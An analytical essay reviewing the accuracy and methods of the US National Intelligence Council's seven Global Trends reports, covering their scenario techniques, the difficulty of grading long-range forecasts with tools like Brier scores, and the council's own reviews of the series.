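# How the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends Reports Have Held Up, and What Their Record Implies for Foreseeing AI Hazards

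## What are the Global Trends reports, and how were they made?

*Global Trends* is a series of seven public reports, published between 1997 and 2021, in which the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) set out how the world might change over the next 13 to 20 years. The reports cover population, economic growth, food and energy, technology, war, and the balance of power among states. Four of the years they looked ahead to (2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025) have now passed, so readers can compare what the reports said with what happened. The comparison is also relevant to how much warning a government can expect from this kind of work about hazards from artificial intelligence.

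The National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. It reports to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, and describes itself as "a center of strategic thinking" serving the President and senior policymakers (quoted in Common Dreams, 2008). The council is small, and the back page of its *Global Trends 2015* (2000) lists a chairman, a vice chairman and about a dozen national intelligence officers. These officers are senior analysts who each cover a region or subject, such as Russia and Eurasia or science and technology. In 2000 the council reported to the Director of Central Intelligence. The post of Director of National Intelligence was created in the reforms that followed the September 11 attacks.

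*Global Trends* differs from the National Intelligence Council's (NIC) ordinary assessments, which carry the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. In the foreword to the 2040 edition, the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC unit that produced the later reports, wrote that the report gave the council's own perspective. It was neither the agencies' official, coordinated view nor US policy.

The NIC wrote mainly for the White House. The Strategic Futures Group offered the report as a framework for policymakers early in each administration, and the University of Denver's *U.S. National Intelligence Council's quadrennial Global Trends reports* describes the series as written for the incoming or re-elected President. The release dates support this. The council released *Global Trends 2015* on 18 December 2000, according to *Overview of Global Trends 2015 Report* (2000), and its sixth report on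 9 January 2017, both within five weeks of an inauguration.

Gregory Treverton (2021), who chaired the NIC in Barack Obama's second term, explains why it publishes the reports even though the President is the customer. He says his policy colleagues would have thanked him for a long secret paper about the distant future but never opened it, whereas press coverage made them ask their assistants what the NIC was doing.

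### The seven editions

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists the reports under the titles below. Each report's horizon is its target year minus its year of publication.

| Title | Published | Target year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2010* | February 1997 (limited issue); November 1997 (public) | 2010 | 13 years |
| *Global Trends 2015: A Dialogue About the Future With Nongovernment Experts* | December 2000 | 2015 | 15 years |
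| *Global Trends 2020: Mapping the Global Future* | 2004 | 2020 | 16 years |
| *Global Trends 2025: A Transformed World* | November 2008 | 2025 | 17 years |
| *Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds* | December 2012 | 2030 | 18 years |
| *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* | January 2017 | 2035 | 18 years |
| *Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World* | March 2021 | 2040 | 19 years |

The 2017 entry, *Paradox of Progress*, came out without a year in its title. ODNI's *NIC Releases Global Trends* (2017) promised trends and scenarios for the next 20 years, while ODNI's later list files the report under 2035. Treverton doubts the last column more generally, because he thinks the 2040 edition, like those before it, in practice looks five to ten years ahead. The series stopped in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, eliminated the Strategic Futures Group. According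 to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, her team found that the draft of the next report broke analytic standards to push a political agenda.

### From workshops to a printed report

Treverton writes that hardly any secret information is much help in forecasting beyond a year or so, which leaves an intelligence body with little advantage over outside forecasters. Spies can learn what a government plans for next spring, but no government knows what birth rates or oil demand will be in 15 years. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, had already told readers of the 2015 edition that it was not a traditional assessment based on classified sources. For forecasts this long, the NIC had to rely on public data, outside experts and computer models, as a university or a bank would.

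For the 2012 edition, the council first commissioned an academic study of its four earlier reports, then had outsiders research particular subjects. The acknowledgements in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) list who contributed what. Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, did extensive research on scarce resources. Strategic Business Insights, a consultancy, advised on disruptive technologies. The firm Oxford Analytica organised a workshop that became the basis for the report's treatment of terrorism. Treverton himself, then at the RAND Corporation, ran a workshop on the changing nature of power. The Bush School at Texas A&M hosted a two-day game to test theories about America's future influence.

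The NIC's overall framework was International Futures, a computer model that the Pardee Center at the University of Denver maintains. The council used it to explore possible futures across many fields at once, from geopolitics to health and education. The model also scores countries' national power. According to a footnote in *Global Trends 2025* (2008), the score combines four weighted factors: GDP, defence spending, population and technology. A country's projected standing therefore depends on the weights the modellers chose as well as on how fast they expected it to grow. In 2012 the NIC used a similar measure when it wrote that Asia would pass North America and Europe combined in global power by 2030, based on GDP, population, military spending and investment in technology.

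The consulting firm McKinsey used a second model, its own Global Growth Model, to work out economic paths for the report's scenarios.

Mathew Burrows, the NIC's counselor, was the principal author and managed the process. The national intelligence officers, who are regional and technical specialists inside the government, reviewed the draft and contributed to it. The NIC then held meetings on the draft in ten US states, many of them at universities, and in close to 20 countries on five continents. It also ran a public blog, which had collected over 140 posts and 71,000 hits by mid-October 2012.

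The council printed a digest of the foreign reactions, which agreed on little. Many reviewers found the draft too optimistic about the progress that technology and individual empowerment would bring, and many thought it neglected identity politics. Some wanted less about China, while others wanted China treated as a major uncertainty. In the final text, the United States was the only country with a chapter treating it as a major uncertainty, which the council added in response to complaints from overseas readers of earlier editions.

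Consultation on this scale brings in objections that a group of Washington analysts might never raise. How the NIC settled the disagreements is less clear. Christopher Kojm, its chairman at the time, described the process in his opening letter but mentioned no step at which contributors put probabilities on their views. Burrows and his colleagues had to use their judgement to weigh what they heard.

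The outreach had grown with every edition. Thomas Fingar, Kojm's predecessor, recalled in 2008 that the first report relied mainly on expertise inside the intelligence agencies. He may have slightly understated the outside involvement, since the scope note of that report, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), describes conferences at the National Defense University in autumn 1996 that included academics, journalists and business people. For the 2015 edition the NIC drew on more outside experts, most of them American. For 2020 it convened six seminars on five continents, and for 2025 it circulated several drafts over the internet. By 2017 the council claimed to have talked with more than 2,500 people in more than 35 countries, in a release that Intelligence Community News reprinted as *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*.

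### Trends, game-changers, scenarios and black swans

Over 24 years the NIC moved a long way from forecasts towards foresight, though it never gave up forecasts altogether. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, definite enough to be checked later. Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures, done to prepare decisions without having to settle on one outcome.

The 1997 edition was close to a forecast. It aimed to present the "most likely consequences" of global trends for the main regions and states in 2010. Its drafters had discussed alternative scenarios at their conferences but chose not to print a long list of them, so readers in effect got one picture of 2010. They also did not try to forecast surprises. They reasoned that genuine breaks with the past are rare and that small changes can add up to large ones, so they concentrated on gradual change.

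Three years later the main text still gave a single outlook, which the NIC now organised around seven "drivers" such as demographics, science and technology, and the role of the United States. But an appendix added four alternative futures, from an "Inclusive Globalization" in which most people prosper to a "Post-Polar World" in which China and Japan come to the brink of a major war. A scenario in this sense is a description of a possible future, usually without a probability. The NIC also drew conclusions that held in all four scenarios, which are more useful to a planner than any single scenario. In each one, American influence wanes, and countries with bad governance and scarce resources fail to benefit from globalisation.

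By the 2008 edition, the scenarios had moved from the appendix into the body of the report, as short pieces of fiction with titles like "October Surprise" and "BRICs' Bust-Up" (the BRICs being Brazil, Russia, India and China). That edition opened with a table of "relative certainties", such as the rise of a world with several great powers, and "key uncertainties", such as whether the world would complete a shift away from oil and gas by 2025.

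The 2012 report gave this division the names that stuck. A megatrend is a development that the NIC expected in any future. There were four:

- growing individual empowerment
- the diffusion of power among states and from states to informal networks
- demographic change, above all ageing
- rising and interlinked demand for food, water and energy

The NIC's six game-changers are variables whose course is uncertain, and it phrased most of them as questions. It asked whether governments would adapt fast enough to harness change, and whether new technologies would arrive in time to raise productivity and relieve the strains of a growing population. The other four concerned the world economy, conflict, regional instability and the role of the United States. It is a little unclear how sure the council was of its megatrends, since Kojm's letter calls them factors that "will likely occur" and the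 executive summary calls them "virtually certain".

The NIC then built four worlds from the possible interactions between megatrends and game-changers. In Stalled Engines, its most plausible worst case, the United States and Europe turn inward, the euro zone unravels and the American energy boom does not happen. In Fusion, its most plausible best case, the threat of a spreading war in South Asia leads the United States, Europe and China to impose a ceasefire. They then cooperate on other issues, and the world economy nearly doubles to $132 trillion by 2030. Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle, named after a standard measure of income inequality, is a fairly rich but divided world. In Nonstate World, coalitions of cities, companies, charities and wealthy individuals take the lead on global problems. The NIC did not assign probabilities to these worlds, and expected the real future to contain elements of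 all four.

The NIC accompanied the scenarios with a table of eight potential "black swans", which it defined as discrete events that would cause large-scale disruption. They included a severe pandemic, a collapse of the European Union, nuclear war and a sudden American retreat from the world. Two entries, a democratic China and a reformed Iran, could have been good news. The NIC used the term loosely. Nassim Taleb, the writer who made it popular, meant an event outside what people had thought possible, but the NIC's list included crippling solar storms, a known hazard with uncertain timing. The NIC itself said such storms recur at intervals of less than a century.

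Later editions kept the scenarios but changed the structure around them. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017) has a chapter on the near future, followed by three scenarios for the distant future, "Islands, Orbits, Communities". The 2021 edition has five scenarios. The Strategic Futures Group began that edition with "structural forces" in demographics, the environment, economics and technology, then examined how people and states might respond, and derived the scenarios from the remaining uncertainties.

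Between 2000 and 2021, the NIC came to treat technology and economics as more predictable. In 2000 it had fairly high confidence in what it wrote about population and natural resources, but called its judgements on science, technology and economic growth more speculative because they depended on decisions that societies had yet to make. In 2012 it classed technology as a game-changer, a category it defined as uncertain. By 2021 it had placed both technology and economics among the structural forces, which it said it could project with "a reasonable degree of confidence". It gave the availability of data and evidence as a reason, but how fast societies adopt a technology still depends on the kind of human decisions that had made the NIC less confident in 2000.

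### The disclaimer

The 1997 scope note warned that any assessment of the future is uncertain, but only later editions explicitly disclaimed prediction. In 2008 Fingar called the study more a description of the factors likely to shape events than a prediction of what would happen. The 2012 edition was the bluntest, stating that the NIC did "not seek to predict the future" and calling that an impossible feat. The 2021 foreword disclaims any "specific prediction of the world in 2040".

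Modesty was part of the motive, but Fingar also wanted policymakers who disliked where events were heading to change course. Kojm wrote that the future is malleable and that human agency matters more than any trend. On that view, a report succeeds if it helps governments avoid a bad outcome it described.

Yet the NIC kept making definite claims. A few pages from its bluntest disclaimer, it projected that the world would have close to 8.3 billion people in 2030, with nearly 60 percent of them in cities, and that China would probably overtake the United States as the largest economy a few years before then.

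## How can a report that says it does not predict be scored?

The NIC's disclaimer applies to each report as a whole, but many individual sentences in the reports are ordinary forecasts. In 1997 the council predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, according to The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012). In a regional supplement to the 2040 edition, ODNI (2021) wrote that over the next five years Russia "probably" would rely on means short of military action to weaken the United States and its alliances. Words such as "will", "likely" and "improbable" commit the writer to a claim that readers can check later, without expecting the NIC to have foreseen everything else about 2010 or 2026. Policymakers need such claims despite the disclaimer, because every policy is itself a claim about the future, according to fp21's newsletter essay *How to Predict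 the Future in Foreign Policy*.

A more serious objection is that governments may act on a warning, as the NIC hoped, and so make it false. Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a post on an international relations blog, argued that accuracy may therefore be the wrong measure. For example, a 1955 US intelligence estimate suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. Officials who reread it two years later found that a moderate course had prevailed, partly because Washington had decided to give Brazil substantial economic aid. If the estimate helped prompt that aid, it was useful even though its forecast was wrong.

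The possibility that readers acted on a report and changed the outcome matters most for claims about American policy, or about countries where the United States has leverage. It matters little for claims about the world's population or the ageing of Japan, which no reader of *Global Trends* could do much to alter. Anyone who excuses a failed claim on these grounds should be able to name the policy that changed the outcome.

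### Claims, scenarios and topics

A single claim is the easiest to score because readers can compare it with the outcome. The NIC's scenarios need a different test because they carry no probabilities, so no outcome could prove one wrong. Stewart Patrick, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Through the Glass Darkly*, complained that the 2012 report offered alternative worlds instead of the probabilities he wanted for each game-changer.

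Even a good scenario will rarely come true in full. If a scenario contains five independent details, each with a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five is about 17 percent. It would be unfair to mark a scenario wrong for one missing detail, or too generous to mark it right for one that came true. A fairer test is whether events stayed within the range that the whole set of scenarios covered. Where the NIC drew a conclusion that held in every scenario, as it did in 2000 about waning American influence, that conclusion is a forecast and can be scored as one.

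Scenario writers can make later scoring easier. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described three ways technology and security might develop over the five years to 2025, then linked them to trends that a crowd of forecasters could put numbers on. The NIC's scenarios have no such link to measurable trends, so a verdict on them depends more on who is judging. Readers may also rate a report's trends and scenarios quite differently. Duncan Green, who reviewed the 2012 edition on an Oxfam blog, thought the NIC had described the trends very well but that its scenarios had the usual flaws of such reports.

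The remaining test is whether the NIC raised the subject at all. This matters because a government that has never thought about a hazard is unlikely to prepare for it. But it is the easiest test to pass, because a long enough list of topics will include nearly everything. Erika Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama who now runs a risk advisory firm, found the same problem in finance. Her *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from fifteen institutions. Only 16 percent named the event that later moved markets, and only three calls explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. She calls an entry like "AI is a risk" a theme rather than a forecast. Credit for raising a topic should therefore depend on how long the list was and how much the NIC said about the mechanism.

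### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Luke Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead usually are. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned a new one. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

Imprecise wording caused much of the trouble. Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beat people at chess would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to score without dispute.

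Precise wording does not help if the data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources to check it against, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. Checking another forecast, of 400 cities with more than a million people, depended on how a city is defined.

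Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions come true. That is a fine record if she gave each a 50 percent chance, but a bad one if she gave each a 90 percent chance.

Finally, there was usually no baseline. A baseline is a simple forecast that a good forecaster ought to beat, such as "no change", a straight continuation of the past trend, or the rate at which similar events have happened before. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether a good score reflects skill or easy questions. Muehlhauser's example of an easy question is whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

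He also doubted that forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked their results. The NIC is a partial exception, because it commissioned a study of its first four reports before writing the fifth.

American intelligence officers had faced most of these obstacles long before. Sherman Kent ran the Office of National Estimates, the CIA body that wrote national intelligence estimates before the NIC existed. Between 1955 and 1962, his office and the other agencies produced about 150 "validity studies", which compared old estimates with later events. The analysts generally sorted judgements into valid, flawed and impossible to determine, but published no percentages and left no record of a common standard. Most of the studies found that the main conclusions had held up.

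A 1958 study shows how little a high average may mean. Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and found that the large majority of judgements were sound. Yet the analysts had missed the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955, and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. Policymakers could not learn about these failures from the high average, though Smith considered them the truly serious ones. He traced the most important errors to analysts' resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

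By 1969 Smith had given up on a complete tally, which he thought would have to cover about 25,000 judgements. Many were conditional or appeared in subordinate clauses, and many were so easy that they would inflate the average. Officials tried again in the 1970s and kept a running score of political estimates for one year. Half of the events never resolved either way. Many of the others happened, but not quite as the analysts had described, or had been almost certain from the start.

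Smith's point about easy questions is a good reason to distrust any single hit rate for *Global Trends*. It is a weaker reason not to score the reports at all, because a scorer can pick out the judgements that mattered most and say how hard each was to get right.

### Horowitz and Tetlock's remedy

Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania proposed an answer in September 2012, three months before the NIC published its fifth report. Their *Foreign Policy* article, "Trending Upward", examined the series in light of research on expert judgement. Tetlock had spent 20 years collecting roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, as The Washington Times (2012) reported, and had found them only slightly more accurate than chance.

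The two doubted that anybody could do much better than chance at forecasting 15 to 20 years ahead. They also noted that the NIC's claims ranged from the definite one about Saddam Hussein to a generic prediction of several great powers by 2025. They wanted the council to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures. In a passage that Farnam Street reprinted, they argued that numbers allow feedback, which allows learning, though the investment "may span decades".

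The aim of that feedback is calibration, which means that the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Tetlock's experts were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time when they said they were 80 or 90 percent confident.

Horowitz and Tetlock also recommended that the NIC run experiments to see which methods improved accuracy. They thought the experiments worth doing even if one were 90 percent sure that the reports could not get better, because a government that makes multibillion-dollar decisions can recover the cost from a very small gain. They also saw benefits besides accuracy. In a passage quoted in *analyzing the future* (2012), they wrote that producing the reports brings the agencies into contact with clever outsiders and makes policymakers step back from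 daily business.

The Duck of Minerva post replied that better numbers might do harm by giving decision-makers unfounded confidence in long-range forecasts. That could happen if the NIC published probabilities and nobody checked them. But publishing scores as well would reduce the risk, because readers could see how often events the council had rated 70 percent likely actually happened.

Ten years later, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) looked at why the agencies had not adopted a related idea, pooling numerical forecasts from many people. For *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, they interviewed national security professionals and identified three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers who had little interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what crowdsourcing platforms could do.

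### What "improbable" was worth

Since the NIC mostly used words, anyone who wants to score its old reports numerically has to translate them. Intelligence analysts call such words estimative language. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent described the analyst's duty as deciding how likely an event was and then finding language that conveyed exactly that judgement to the reader. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, now tells analysts to choose from fixed sets of terms, each with its own range:

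| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |

In its 2004 report, the NIC called it "improbable" that Moscow would reassert control over former Soviet states. On this scale, "improbable" means a 20 to 45 percent chance.

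The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, used it in its forecasting tournaments, according to the National Academies. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance to an event that then happened gets (0.20 − 1)², or 0.64.

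| Forecast | Score if Moscow reasserted control | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Improbable", read as 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| "Improbable", read as 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Baseline: always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Baseline: no change (0%) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If Moscow did not reassert control, the NIC scored better than a forecaster who always says 50 percent but worse than one who always expects no change. If Moscow did, both comparisons reverse. So the choice of baseline matters a good deal, and one result is not enough to tell whether the NIC's judgement was sound.

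Over many forecasts, the Brier score rewards honesty. If 30 percent of a large set of events happen, a forecaster who says 30 percent each time will average 0.21. If she exaggerates her confidence and says 10 percent each time, her average worsens to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 percent every time.

The larger difficulty with the Moscow claim is deciding whether the event happened. Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. A strict judge might say that Moscow reasserted control, because it took back territory from a former Soviet state by force. Another judge might say that the NIC meant control over whole countries, and that Russia seized one peninsula while losing more of its influence over the government in Kyiv. With "improbable" read as 20 percent, the NIC scores 0.64 from the first judge and 0.04 from the second, a gap of 0.60. Changing the probability within the "improbable"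 range moves the score by at most 0.34, so the vagueness of the event affects the score more here than the vagueness of the probability.

The 2021 claim that Moscow would avoid military action against the United States and its alliances has a similar flaw. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine within a year, but one could still defend the claim because Ukraine is not a US treaty ally.

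The scale is also newer than the report. The Director of National Intelligence first signed the directive in 2007, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) dates the revised version to 2 January 2015, ten years after the report. The analysts of 2004 could not have had its ranges in mind. As late as 2007, the agencies explained in an estimate on Iran only that "unlikely" meant a less than even chance. Even after the directive, not everyone used its framework. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports in The Cipher Brief that a tiny percentage of them did. The figures in the table above illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure what the NIC believed.

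### Hindsight and selective quotation

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s neither liberals nor conservatives predicted the direction in which Mikhail Gorbachev would take the Soviet Union, yet virtually everybody had a compelling explanation afterwards. The bias can distort a report's score in both directions. It makes an omission look careless when few people at the time would have thought to include the subject. It can also make a vague sentence look far-sighted, because the reader fills in the details that the writer left out.

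Selective quotation is easier to spot. When the NIC released its 2012 report, *The Washington Times* listed the failures of the 1997 edition. The council had not predicted the Asian financial crisis or the crash of 2008, and had expected the transformation of North Korea to end military tension on the peninsula within 15 years. These are real failures, but the reporter left out the correct prediction about Saddam Hussein. The newsletter NightWatch, carried by Townhall (2012), went further. It said that it was hard to imagine a trends assessment as wrong as *Global Trends 2010* and that the financial crisis had falsified almost every prediction in it, though the crisis had no bearing on whether Saddam would still be in power.

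NightWatch also remarked that nobody would knowingly go to a doctor with a 60 percent cure rate, but that depends on the disease. Sixty percent would be terrible for ear infections and excellent for pancreatic cancer. A forecaster's record likewise needs to be compared with a baseline.

Admirers can be just as selective. Mouynes gives the example of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting a war between the United States and Iran, though most of his hundreds of predictions were wrong or remain unresolved. Muehlhauser found the same pattern in arguments about long-range forecasting, where optimists list a few old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists list a few that failed badly.

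### The five grades

The sections on geopolitics, numbers, pandemics and technology all use the same five grades.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | What the NIC described came about by the target year | Saddam Hussein out of power by 2010 (1997 edition) |
| Right direction but wrong size or speed | The change was under way by the target year, but was larger, smaller, faster or slower than the NIC wrote | An economy that grows as forecast, but half as much |
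| Wrong | It did not happen, or the opposite did | An end to military tension in Korea (1997 edition) |
| Not checkable | Loose wording, missing data or an unmet condition rules out a verdict | Growing "individual empowerment" (2012 edition) |
| Not mentioned | Something important happened, and the edition has nothing on it | The 2008 financial crisis (1997 edition) |

The grade for right direction is the easiest to abuse. A *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book on expert judgement, reprinted in *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005), lists the excuses experts gave when their predictions failed: they were "just off on timing", almost right, or wrong for the right reasons. To earn this grade, a claim needs evidence that the change had begun by the target year. Without that evidence, the claim is graded wrong, even if the change may still happen. For numerical claims, the forecast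 appears beside the outcome, because any cut-off between "correct" and "wrong size" is arbitrary.

Claims that use "may" or "could" usually count as uncheckable. The agencies explained in 2007 that analysts use such words when they cannot assess how likely something is.

The claims come from an edition's summary or key judgements, or from a named reviewer who singled them out, and the source is given for each. The NIC filled its summaries with what it thought most important, so that selection does not depend on what happened later. Reviewers choose knowing the outcome and tend to pick dramatic cases, so counting the hits among their picks does not give a hit rate for the edition.

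The grades are this reference's own unless the text names another grader. Mouynes had a second researcher score every outlook independently, but these grades had no such check. Claims about 2030, 2035 and 2040 get only interim grades because a trend that seems to match a claim in 2026 can still reverse before the target year.

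## What did the government's own reviews of the series conclude?

The NIC reviewed its earlier reports in 2000, 2008, 2012 and 2021, mainly to improve the next edition, but it does not appear to have published a count of which forecasts came true. In the most important review, in 2012, reviewers the NIC had commissioned concluded that it foresaw the direction of change but tended to underestimate the speed. In 2025 a new Director of National Intelligence judged the series much more harshly and ended it.

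### The comparisons of 2000 and 2008

In *Global Trends 2015*, the National Intelligence Council included a box on how its assessments had changed since the 1997 edition. It said it had "tested" the 1997 judgements over four years, which in practice meant presenting them at briefings, conferences and public talks, where audiences challenged some and confirmed others. The 1997 edition looked ahead to 2010, which was still a decade away, so this process checked the judgements more against audiences' opinions than against events.

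The one clear failure the NIC admitted was not foreseeing the financial crisis of 1997–98. The crisis began in Thailand in July 1997, between the first report's limited release in February and its public release in November. In response, the NIC took more account of obstacles to development in East Asia, though its overall projections stayed fairly optimistic. It also warned that a sustained financial crisis could undo its forecast of a return to the high world growth rates of the 1960s and early 1970s.

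The NIC also became more pessimistic about sub-Saharan Africa, partly because of the spread of AIDS, and less certain how China would behave towards its neighbours. It saw little reason to change its view of the Middle East. It thought a jump in oil revenues supported its 1997 judgement that demand for oil from OPEC, the exporters' cartel, would rise. The jump is weak evidence for this, because revenues can also rise when output cuts raise prices, and OPEC had cut output in 1999.

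Much of the box described changes in emphasis. The NIC gave more weight to globalisation, governance and technology. It also added American dominance as a separate influence, because many countries were by then debating US "hegemony". Later events could not prove these editorial decisions right or wrong.

In 2008 the National Intelligence Council compared its new edition with the one from 2004. It listed these main differences:

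| Subject | 2004 edition (looking to 2020) | 2008 edition (looking to 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | The United States stays dominant, and most major powers have given up trying to balance it | The United States is prominent, but one of many actors |
| Energy | There is enough in the ground to meet demand, though politics may disrupt supply | Scarcity drives relations between states, and the world is moving to other fuels |
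| Economic growth | Probably strong, barring major shocks | Probably strong, barring major shocks, but such shocks are highly likely |

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) also thought the main novelty was the forecast of a multipolar world, one with several great powers.

The NIC gave no reasons in the comparison, but some appear elsewhere in the report. High oil and commodity prices had enriched Russia and the Gulf states, while manufacturing had moved to Asia. The NIC also expected that oil production outside OPEC would not keep pace with demand. It did not say whether its 2004 judgements had been mistaken, or reasonable when made but since overtaken by events. The difference matters to anyone trying to learn from the change, because the NIC would need a better method if it had made mistakes, but might not if the events were unforeseeable.

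The comparison is also misleading about the 2008 edition. It describes a world in transition to "cleaner fuels" and projects that new technologies will provide substitutes for fossil fuels. But in the edition's executive summary, the NIC expected a shift from oil towards natural gas, coal and other alternatives, and coal is not a cleaner fuel. The NIC also judged that new energy technologies would probably not be commercially viable and widespread by 2025.

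On a separate page headed "A Cautionary Tale", the NIC considered why long-range forecasts fail. It wrote that twentieth-century experts had mostly extended existing trends in a straight line, so few foresaw the slaughter of the First World War or the dangers of the Great Depression. It concluded that individual leaders matter, that rapid economic change tends to bring political instability, and that rivalry between states causes more sudden breaks than technology does. The NIC conceded that it had often underestimated the impact of technology, but gave no example.

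### The study of 2012

The NIC's most thorough review came before its fifth report. It commissioned an academic study of the first four editions, which looked for persistent blind spots, biases and strengths, and then held a conference on how to fix the weaknesses. Kojm, the council's chairman at the time, wrote that the "overall positive review" had encouraged the council, though he accepted that it needed to make changes. The National Intelligence Council printed a summary in *Global Trends 2030* with six recommendations:

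| Recommendation | The reviewers' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Say more about the US role | The NIC had assumed that the United States was central. It needed to ask how other powers would respond if American strength declined or decisively returned |
| Clarify the roles of states and nonstate actors | The NIC had described the gradual rise of nonstate actors, such as companies and criminal networks, but not how it saw their role compared with that of states |
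| Get a better grasp of time and speed | The NIC had foreseen the direction of change but tended to underestimate its rate |
| Discuss crises and discontinuities more | The word "trends" in the titles suggests continuity. The NIC needed a framework relating trends, sudden breaks and crises |
| Pay more attention to ideology | Movements on the scale of fascism and communism might not return, but smaller political and social shifts also drive behaviour |
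| Trace second- and third-order consequences | The effects of an event have effects of their own. War games and simulations could show how governments might react at a tipping point |

The NIC did not say who wrote the study, either in this summary or in the version on its blog, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The full text seems never to have become public. Soon after the report's release, David Adesnik, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* that the full study was not available "for the moment".

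The public therefore has only the extracts that the NIC selected, and the NIC edited the most important one. On the blog, the sentence about underestimated speed contains a word in square brackets and ends with an ellipsis, which show that the NIC replaced one word and cut others. The changes may be harmless, but the public can't check them against the original.

The reviewers' finding about speed is plausible for China. In 2008 the NIC expected China to have the world's second-largest economy by 2025, a rank it reached in 2010. It is harder to tell whether the same error affected the rest of the series. The reviewers wrote that reading the four reports together "leaves a strong impression" of underestimated change, which is a judgement from careful reading, not a measurement. Only one of the four target years had passed when they wrote, so they could say that events were so far moving in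 the direction the NIC had described, but not where things would stand in 2015, 2020 or 2025.

Their praise for the NIC's sense of direction, which they summed up as "China up, Russia down", is also open to challenge. The NIC did write about Russia's declining power in 2000, but in 2008 it thought that by 2025 Russia might become richer and more powerful if it invested in its people and diversified its economy, or decline significantly if it did not and oil prices stayed moderate. Because the 2008 forecast included both outcomes, the NIC deserves little credit for whichever one occurred.

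David Gordon, an intelligence officer who helped put together the 2000 report, defended its view of Russia in Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014). Speaking in the year Russia annexed Crimea, he said the country had had ups and downs but remained "a great power in decline". By his reading, a country can become more dangerous to its neighbours while its underlying strength shrinks, so a forecast of decline needs to define the term before anyone can judge whether it was correct.

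Adesnik thought the NIC had sometimes got the direction of change wrong too. Besides the failed forecast about Korea, he cited the 1997 expectation that Russia's central government would keep losing authority to the provinces and to nongovernmental organisations. He also disputed a claim by Mathew Burrows, the principal author of the 2012 report, that events after 2008 had vindicated the NIC's worries about Europe. The NIC had warned in 2004 about a shrinking workforce and costly welfare programmes, but its main finding in that edition was that an enlarged Europe could become more influential in the world, and it asked whether Europe could become a superpower.

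### Did later editions follow the advice?

The NIC responded quickly on the US role, giving the subject its own chapter and its own game-changer in 2012. Adesnik found the result confused. The NIC wrote that the era of American ascendancy was "fast winding down", yet expected the United States to remain "first among equals". It didn't define hegemony or unipolarity (a world with a single dominant power), so readers had no baseline for measuring a decline.

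The 2017 edition drew a different complaint. According to The Washington Times (2017), the NIC again expected American dominance to end. But *National Intelligence Council report presents many questions, few answers*, a commentary in The Hill, objected that the edition treated the United States as one actor among many and ignored how much US policy would shape events. The commentator suspected the NIC of avoiding a politically sensitive subject because Donald Trump was about to take office. American choices mattered more in the 2021 edition's scenarios. In one of the five, the United States and its allies lead a revival of democracy, and in another the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence.

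The NIC became clearer about which state and nonstate actors matter than about how much each matters. In 2012 it wrote that even countries with large economies and populations would need to work through networks to use their strength effectively. It left open how far power would shift, since nonstate actors take the lead in only one of its four scenarios. In 2017 it forecast that a widening range of "states, organizations and empowered individuals" would shape geopolitics, but it did not rank them. It organised part of the 2021 edition around the question, analysing individuals and society, states, and the international system separately.

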